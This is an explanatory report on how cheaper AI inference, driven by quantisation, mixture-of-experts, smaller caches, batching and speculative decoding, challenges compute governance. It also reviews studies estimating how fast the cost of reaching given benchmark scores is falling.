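# How Cheaper AI Inference Changes Compute Governance

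## What is inference, and what does compute governance count?

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output, such as an answer or computer code. Training is the earlier process that produces the model. Both use computing power, or compute. Governments have begun to regulate AI through compute by attaching legal duties to large amounts of it, restricting sales of the chips that supply it and asking who is renting it. This practice, called compute governance, took shape when training was the expensive and visible step, and when training compute gave a fair idea of what a model could do. Running a model at a given level of performance has since become far cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the price falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the performance level. Rules that apply mainly to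 training may fail to address many of the effects of cheaper inference.

### The arithmetic of training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the values of the numbers inside it, which are called parameters or weights. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each calculation of these probabilities is called a forward pass. During training, software also compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, works backwards through the function to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Developers first do this over trillions of tokens (pre-training), then refine the model with further training (post-training).

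All this work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. In compute governance, rules about models are based on the total FLOP used in training, while rules about chips and data centres are based on how many operations the hardware can perform each second.

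Two approximations cover most of what follows. In a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward step costs about twice as much, because, as the appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, it has to work out corrections for both the parameters and the inputs. That brings the total for a training token to six operations per parameter:

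- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Kaplan and colleagues set out both figures in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, offers the first figure to companies that need to work out whether the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on them.

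Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running it takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. This is a middling model by present standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly 80 times as much.

A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, one 45-billionth of the compute used to train it. Dividing one formula by the other cancels the parameter count, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For this model, that is 45 trillion tokens. If a billion people each asked for one such answer a day, the model would reach that total in 45 days, even without counting the tokens in their questions.

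Pistillo and colleagues note that for a widely used model, the running total of inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Leading developers appear to split their overall compute more evenly, since they keep training new models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI relies on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

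The training run that produces the finished model uses less than half of even the research and training compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the experiments and trial runs that come before it. If that minority share holds for OpenAI, its final runs took less than a quarter of its compute in 2025. Yet most estimates of "training compute" measure the final run. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for the term, and the EU's definition is wider than the usual one. When a developer uses a model to write private training data for the next one, the European Commission counts the inference compute used to write that data as training compute, including the compute used for any text the developer discarded.

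The approximations suit "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, but many recent models are not dense. They also leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, and attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a fuller formula, by which attention adds about 1 per cent to the compute per token when the text is 1,000 tokens long, and nearly doubles it at 100,000. The short formula therefore underestimates the compute needed to read long documents, or to let a model work for hours on one task with all its notes in its input.

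Another method estimates training compute without knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The European Commission applies it to a model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip. Assuming that the chips ran at half their top speed, the Commission arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It asks companies only for an estimate within 30 per cent, which is a small error when models differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The method appeals to regulators because chip numbers and running times are recorded, whichever formula the developer prefers.

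### Why governments reached for compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute, one of the three technical ingredients of an AI model alongside data and algorithms, matters a great deal and is unusually easy to govern.

Sastry and colleagues argue from the historical record that compute matters. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers spent more compute on training them. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. A regulator who wanted to find the most capable models could therefore start with the largest training runs. But better algorithms can weaken this correlation between training compute and capability, and Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic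 progress among the weaknesses of their proposal.

The claim that compute is governable rests on four properties. The first is that large amounts of it are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. The second is that compute is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Two parties cannot use the same chip for different work at once, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a customer. By contrast, a published algorithm or a leaked file of parameters can spread at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

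Compute is also easier to quantify than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In 2024 Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

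Pistillo and colleagues also stress the practical advantages of training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a legal duty can apply before a dangerous model exists. Training the largest models also costs so much that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. They recommend using training compute as a filter that triggers closer examination, not as a measure of danger in itself.

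Running inference for a service with hundreds of millions of users takes big data centres, which are as visible as those used for training. But Sastry and colleagues thought that a few dozen chips might be enough to run a single copy of a model, and concluded that authorities would find it extremely hard to detect every computer running a given model. This was one of their main reasons for regulating development as well as use, so the emphasis on training came partly from the difficulty of monitoring inference. That difficulty grows as capable models need fewer chips to run.

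Four kinds of instrument have grown out of this reasoning or alongside it:

- Training thresholds place legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, for example 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act.
- Chip export controls forbid the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to certain countries, China above all.
- Monitoring of data centres and cloud customers requires the owners of large clusters to report them and cloud companies to check who is renting their chips.
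- Controls on access to models determine who may use a model or hold a copy of its parameters, through checks on users, security against theft and decisions about whether to publish the parameters.

Controls on access do not count compute, but their effect depends on it, because a stolen or downloaded model is useful only to someone who can afford to run it.

### Cheaper answers and better answers

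Discussions of inference often conflate efficiency gains with inference scaling. Efficiency gains lower the cost of getting the same result. Inference scaling raises the cost of a task because it uses more compute to get a better result from the same model.

The compute for a task is roughly 2 × parameters × tokens. An efficiency gain either reduces this compute, for example by getting the same quality from a smaller model, or makes each operation cheaper. Inference scaling increases the compute per task. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024, or generate many attempts and have a program pick the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a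 few orders of magnitude. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Users can also direct the extra compute where it is most useful, for example by using a thousand times more on one hard problem and no more on the rest.

If the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier reasons for 50,000 tokens where it used to answer in 1,000, the compute for the task rises fifty-fold, from 1.4 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^15 FLOP, ignoring attention. If a model with 7 billion parameters can do the same reasoning equally well a year later, the task takes 7 × 10^14 FLOP, five times the compute of the original short answer. If the price of each operation also falls five-fold, the user pays the same for the long answer as they used to pay for the short one.

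The order in which these changes arrive affects policy conclusions. Ord reasons that if developers use a hundred times as much inference compute per task, the chips they own can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model, and a thief who steals its parameters still faces most of the cost of using it. Both points hold as long as efficiency doesn't change. A hundred-fold gain in efficiency would restore the original number of copies and make the stolen parameters worth having again. Whether inference scaling makes advanced AI scarcer or more widespread therefore depends on whether the number of tokens needed per task rises faster than the cost of each token falls.

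So far the savings have not reduced the industry's total demand for compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that costs were plummeting but use was growing even faster, so overall spending kept rising. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital investment in the year. Economists call this a rebound effect, or in its extreme form the Jevons paradox. Counting chips also misses some of the growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, at 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An authority that measured only raw computing capacity would have understated the year's growth in usable inference by a factor of about 1.8.

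## How do better algorithms make inference cheaper?

The formula of two operations per parameter gives the arithmetic needed to generate a token, but arithmetic rarely limits the speed of a single answer. A chip has to fetch a parameter from memory before using it, and modern chips calculate much faster than they fetch. Many methods of making inference cheaper therefore fetch less data or produce more tokens per fetch.

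*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple ceiling on the speed of a model with one user:

- maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, which for Nvidia's H100 is 3.35 terabytes. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). The H100 can read the whole model about 48 times a second, so at one token per reading it can write at most 48 tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 35 GB and the limit rises to about 96. Writing 48 tokens a second takes 6.7 × 10^12 operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

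An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 4 GB. Dividing a phone's memory bandwidth of 77 GB a second by that size shows that the phone can generate about 19 tokens a second. Current flagship phones achieve roughly that speed.

Actual speeds fall below the ceiling. In tests on Nvidia's Orin Nano Super, a small computer, the software in *LazyWeights* (2026) used 40 to 64 per cent of the available bandwidth. On the Nano, another small board, arithmetic was so slow that fetching fewer bytes saved little time. A 7-billion-parameter model did not fit in the Nano's memory, so its speed depended on the much slower storage drive.

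Unlike an answer, a prompt is available in full from the start, so the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. The chip's arithmetic speed then limits how fast it can process the prompt, and an input token usually costs much less than an output token.

### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation reduces that number, typically to 8 or 4. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest value available at that scale. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter, and can let the model generate text up to four times as fast for a single user.

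Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits makes it somewhat less accurate. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) measured this loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. At 16 bits, the model averaged 79.7 per cent on four standard tests. With 4-bit weights, it kept 98.1 per cent of that score under the best combination of number format and rounding method, and 93.5 per cent under the worst. The loss was larger than average on school mathematics problems, where the share of wrong answers rose from 14.9 to 17.3 per cent even under the best combination.

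Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, is more accurate than MXFP4, an open standard that more kinds of chip support, but better software has since narrowed the gap. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes two adjustments that reduce it from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent on average. Developers can also train a model to tolerate the rounding, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for most of the weights in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

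Quantisation leaves the number of operations unchanged. The benefit of the 4-bit weights in DeepSeek's V4 models comes from lower memory use, because existing chips do the arithmetic no faster than they would with 8-bit weights. An authority that measured inference in FLOP would see no saving, although the same hardware could now serve more people.

### Using only part of the model for each token

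A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and the model skips the rest. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It therefore needs about 1/23 of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token.

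The 23-fold figure overstates the gain, because a dense model with 117 billion parameters would probably be more capable. A fairer comparison holds quality constant. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, comes close to this. The developers trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion on the same data. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with a seventh of the active parameters. It also used a new form of attention, which may account for some of the gain.

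*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and training it took about a tenth as much compute per token. Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as comparable or better. The ratio is roughly the same for inference, because inference compute also depends on the number of active parameters.

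However, the router may send the next token to any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. At 16 bits, the mixture-of-experts model in *K2-Horizon* takes up 75 GB and its dense counterpart 70 GB. The method therefore suits computers with plenty of memory, even if that memory is slow. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek's V2 model, with 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, can generate nearly 20 tokens a second on a personal computer with a suitable chip. Dense models of similar quality typically generate fewer than ten. The full V3 model was almost as fast on a server that cost about $10,000 and had one consumer graphics card.

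### Keeping long texts in less memory

A language model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the text so far and uses them to compute attention. This key-value cache saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token, but the chip has to read the cache as well as the weights each time.

The cache grows with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues give its size as 516 kilobytes per token for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 328 kilobytes for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. At 100,000 tokens, the Qwen model's cache takes up 33 GB, nearly as much as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits. Reading the cache then takes about as long as reading the weights, which roughly halves generation speed.

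DeepSeek's V3 model compresses the keys and values into one shorter list, which reduces the cache to 70 kilobytes per token. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens and uses sparse attention, in which a small scoring component rates the stored entries and the model attends only to those with the highest ratings. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters.

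*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a still smaller cache. Its layers share parts of the cache, and the main entries are stored at 4 bits. The part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed and 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens fit into less than 1 GB, while V3 would have needed 70 GB. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computing work per token by only a quarter, if lower-precision operations are counted as less work. In the dense 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, attention nearly doubled the work per token at 100,000 tokens.

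Anyone can calculate the cache sizes from the published design and download the model to check them. The claim that quality did not suffer is based on DeepSeek's own tests, in which the new model did better overall than the previous Flash model. But the new model is nearly twice as large and had more training data, so the comparison does not show how compression alone affected quality.

### Getting more tokens from each reading of the weights

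A chip that has fetched a parameter can use it for many people's requests at once. This is called batching. At each step, the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, plus a separate cache for every request, as *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) sets out:

- bytes read per step = weights + number of requests × cache per request

If the 70-billion-parameter model ran at 4 bits on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, and had a cache the size of Qwen's, each request with 2,000 tokens of text would use 0.66 GB of cache. A single user would get at most 94 tokens a second. With 32 requests processed together, the chip would read 56 GB per step, and each user would get up to 60 tokens a second. The chip would produce about 1,900 tokens a second in total, 20 times as many as with one user, at the same cost per hour.

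Long texts remove most of this advantage. At 40,000 tokens, each request needs 13 GB of cache, and only three requests fit in memory beside the weights. Total output reaches 135 tokens a second, about twice what one such request would get alone. A smaller cache therefore helps a large operator mainly by letting it serve more requests per chip.

Wasted memory, like a large cache, limits how many requests can be served at once. Older serving software reserved enough space for the longest answer a request might produce, and most of that space stayed empty. Software with paged memory allocates the cache in small blocks as the text grows, which leaves room for more requests.

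An operator has to choose between low cost and speed for each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of AI chips, describe this as a trade-off between "interactivity" (the tokens per second each user receives) and throughput (the tokens per second each chip produces for all users). Throughput largely determines the cost per token.

Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, even when there is only one user. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This pass takes little longer than generating one token, because the chip fetches the large model's weights only once. The software accepts a proposed token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's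 probability divided by the draft model's. After the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and takes a token from the large model instead. This rule gives every possible output exactly the same probability as if the large model had worked alone.

The gain depends on how predictable the text is. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's latest version of the method on several models. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each pass yielded an average of 5.6 tokens in mathematics and 5.1 in code, but only 3.5 in ordinary conversation. DeepSeek then introduced the method in its public service, replacing a system that proposed only one token at a time. Users received answers 57 to 85 per cent faster, while the system's total output stayed the same.

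Checking a proposed token that turns out to be wrong takes capacity from other users when a chip is busy. Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek had therefore stayed with one proposed token. The new system checks four to six tokens per request when demand is moderate and fewer as demand rises. Rejected tokens also add operations, so speculative decoding increases the FLOP used for inference even though it makes inference faster and often cheaper.

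### Training small models for longer

Developers pay for training once but for inference with every token. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter, a result usually called the Chinchilla rule. The rule doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use can spend less overall by training a smaller model on far more text.

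The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. By the training formula, that took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have trained an 88-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens. That model would presumably have been more capable, but it would have needed more than 12 times the arithmetic per token and would not have fitted on an ordinary graphics card.

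Developers increasingly train models that are smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Ruiloba Portilla found that, relative to the rule, published models shrank by a factor of about 0.58 a year, or roughly by half every 15 months. It is uncertain how far this can go. Among the studies that Ruiloba Portilla reviews, one found no harm from training on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, while another put the critical size at about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla optimum. A third found that very small models fail to learn rare and complex tasks however much data they see, because common tasks use up their limited capacity.

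Better data and training methods also allow a smaller model to replace a larger one. DeepSeek's V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, yet before post-training it outscored V3.2 on most of the company's internal tests. Developers can use distillation to transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one.

### Reasoning in fewer tokens

A reasoning model that reaches the same answer in half as many tokens cuts the cost of generating tokens by at least half. Developers can encourage this in training. DeepSeek, for instance, used a penalty on tokens to control how long V4.1-Flash reasons.

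The evidence for actual savings is weaker here than for the other methods. Ruiloba Portilla plotted the scores of the ten best models in each half-year against the number of tokens they used, and found that newer models scored higher for the same number, but that the number at which scores peaked also tended to rise. Someone content with last year's quality could therefore pay for fewer tokens, while frontier developers have used many more to get better results. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *The Price of Progress* (2026) that a reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per task.

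Small models can lose part of their advantage if they need more tokens to match larger ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the Flash version matches the larger Pro version on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer. Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters, so, ignoring attention, Flash saves arithmetic only if it needs less than 3.8 times as many tokens.

### Who can use which savings

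These methods help some users more than others. The table sorts them by how they affect the number of operations, and by how much they help a person with one machine and an operator handling many requests at once.

| Method | Operations per token | One user, one machine | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Unchanged | Large gain in memory and speed | Room for larger batches |
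| Small models trained for longer | Fewer | Large gain | Large gain |
| Shorter reasoning | About the same, but fewer tokens | Full gain | Full gain |
| Smaller caches and sparse attention | Fewer, for long texts | Useful for long texts | Many more requests per chip |
| Speculative decoding | More | Large gain in speed | Smaller gain when busy |
| Mixture-of-experts | Several times fewer | Faster, if all experts fit in memory | Large gain, but only with very large batches |
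| Batching | Unchanged | None | Roughly 20-fold in the example above |
| Experts spread over many chips | Unchanged | None | About five-fold in a test by LMSYS |

Quantisation and small models help someone with a single graphics card the most. Quantised to 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB, which fits on many gaming cards and some phones. Small operators can also benefit from batching, since a batch of 32 requests achieved most of the gain in the worked example.

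Researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models favour large operators. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, class the method among those that help mainly when a lot of compute is available, because such models need large memories and fast connections between chips. Their classification concerns training, but Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cost of inference. Among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs gave the best value at medium and high levels of spending, while dense models remained cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues caution that the mixture-of-experts models in their sample were often newer and may have been better for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues, however, recommend the method for personal computers.

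A mixture-of-experts model is efficient with one request or with thousands, but much less so in between. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. If 32 tokens arrive together and each expert is equally likely to be chosen, they need about 163 different experts. The chip then fetches about five experts per token instead of eight, a modest saving, whereas a dense model would cut its fetching per token by a factor of 32. Zhao and colleagues consider about 32 tokens per expert a good balance, which for V3 means processing at least 1,024 tokens at a time.

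LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured what an operator gains at that scale. LMSYS, which develops open-source software for running models, had 96 H100 chips and compared two setups. One ran each copy of V3 on 16 chips, and the other spread the experts over 72 chips for the writing phase. In the second setup, each chip held fewer weights and had more memory free for caches, so batches could be four times as large. Output per chip rose 5.2-fold. LMSYS estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged.

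The test also shows why few organisations can use this method fully. Each chip handled 256 requests, so the 72 chips together needed more than 18,000 at once. Some experts were used far more than others, and output would have fallen by more than half without software to spread the load. Users waited between two and five seconds for the first token and then received about ten a second. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a common type of data-centre network between the chips would also limit V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user. In theory, the much faster links inside Nvidia's 72-chip systems would raise that limit to about 1,200.

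The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* summarises figures DeepSeek published for its own service. Over 24 hours, the company's models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. They ran on an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A server could read 73,700 tokens a second or write 14,800. The reading figure includes the 56 per cent of input tokens whose keys and values the system had stored from earlier requests. LMSYS puts the reading rate without those tokens at 32,200 a second.

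At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the service cost $87,072 a day, or about $0.52 per million tokens written, including the expense of reading the inputs. DeepSeek calculated a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of that cost, assuming every user paid the full price of its most expensive model. Actual revenue was much lower, because many users paid less or nothing.

If the $10,000 server described by Zhao and colleagues ran nonstop for three years at 20 tokens a second, it would generate 1.9 billion tokens at about $5.30 per million, before electricity. That is roughly ten times DeepSeek's figure for the same model, and the gap would be wider if the server sat idle for part of the day. A company competing with DeepSeek for customers could not accept that cost, but a person who wanted to use the model privately might well do so, since the server could still generate 1.7 million tokens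 a day.

Large operators have an advantage because few others have both many well-connected chips and enough requests to keep them busy, not because their software is secret. DeepSeek published its methods and much of its code, and within months LMSYS came within 7 per cent of the company's own benchmark for writing speed, although it had to simulate one component. An organisation can fill the batches without customers by running thousands of AI agents or having a model attempt the same problem thousands of times. At $2 per chip-hour, it could rent 96 chips for about $4,600 a day.

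## How fast is the price falling, and how much is due to algorithms?

AI companies rarely publish what it costs them to run a model, so most estimates of the trend start from the prices they charge. A researcher picks a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), finds the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and measures how fast that lowest price fell. Estimates range from about fivefold to several hundredfold a year, mostly because their methods differ. Better algorithms explain only part of any fall in price.

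### The cost of reaching a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September, tracked the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It measured cost per task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens a model needs. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

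The rate varied by subject. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The summary adds that coarser evidence suggests the overall rate has held since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

Costs also fell fastest when a level of performance was new. Just after a model first reached a benchmark score, the cost of matching that score fell by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye think companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The slowdown was pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks, according to *AI gets cheaper, but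 human thought remains priceless* in the Hindustan Times.

The price in Roodman and Bye's main example fell much faster than the average. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. The 75 per cent appears to include a correction for guessing, because Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25 per cent, which becomes 75 per cent after the correction on a test with four options per question.

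Both the starting and final figures in this example have problems. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April, so either the name or the date is wrong. The final figure, $0.0004, almost certainly reflects a price cut. Luna cost $6 per million output tokens in early July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices. On 30 July OpenAI cut that to $1.20 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). At the original price, $0.0004 would have bought fewer than 70 output tokens, too few for much reasoning about a hard physics question. At the new price it buys about 330. Without the cut, the fall would have been 145-fold.

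### Why other studies found different rates

The often-quoted range of 9- to 900-fold a year comes from a 2025 Epoch AI study. For each new record score on six benchmarks, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the lowest price per token among models that achieved at least that score. The median fall was 50-fold a year. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long answers make prices per token misleading, so the study provides little evidence about the models that now lead the field.

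Some of its trend lines also had very few data points. For example, only four models set the trend for the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens between June 2024 and February 2025. Extending this 33-fold fall in less than eight months to a full year gives a fall of more than 250-fold, but nobody had observed a full year at that pace.

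Measuring tokens instead of the cost of a task can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell nearly nine-fold but cost fell only about three-fold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. A study of token prices would therefore have recorded an increase. A three-fold fall in cost over eight months is about five-fold a year, the lower end of the 5- to 10-fold that Epoch AI gave at the time as a very rough general trend.

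Gundlach and colleagues also measured the cost of whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, and took past prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

- log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It gives more weight to a gain from 95 to 96 per cent than to one from 50 to 51. The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes at a fixed score.

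In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Among the remaining models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. These estimates are imprecise. The 90 per cent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond is 2.4 to 11.5. The SWE-bench Verified estimate has only 13 data points and an interval of 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

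The estimates depend heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, not just the ones that improved on earlier offers, the fall shrank to 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond and 7-fold for mathematics. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of reaching various scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-fitting trend lines came to 32,000-fold, because one line included o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had a high price per token and used many tokens. Without that line, the average was 27-fold.

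The estimated rate of decline can change several-fold depending on whether cost is regressed on date or date on cost. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) covers WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Its headline estimate is a fall of about 64-fold a year. On the same data, regressing cost on date gives 33-fold, while regressing date on cost gives 146-fold.

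Studies also cover different periods and levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' data start in 2024, so they miss the first price falls after GPT-3 and GPT-4. In those data, the cost of the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold. This spread, like the slowdown that Roodman and Bye describe, makes a single annual rate a poor guide to any particular capability. The best evidence for an average across capabilities comes from Roodman and from Gundlach and colleagues, who priced whole tasks in several subjects, included reasoning models, and found falls of roughly 5- to 13-fold a year. Falls were much faster in Ruiloba Portilla's study and the WeirdML analysis, which also used whole-task prices and included reasoning models, but Ruiloba Portilla's result depends heavily on how the trend lines are weighted, and the WeirdML analysis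 covers only programming.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

A model can become cheaper to use because it needs less computing, because chips improve, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the first cause by removing the effects of the other two.

Gundlach and colleagues began with open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer these, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, explains that if one provider charges far more than its costs, another can make money by charging less. Among open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the hardware cost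 of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing by that factor leaves yearly falls of about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they attribute to algorithms. They attribute the gap between open-weight models and the whole market to competition.

| Annual fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
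| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

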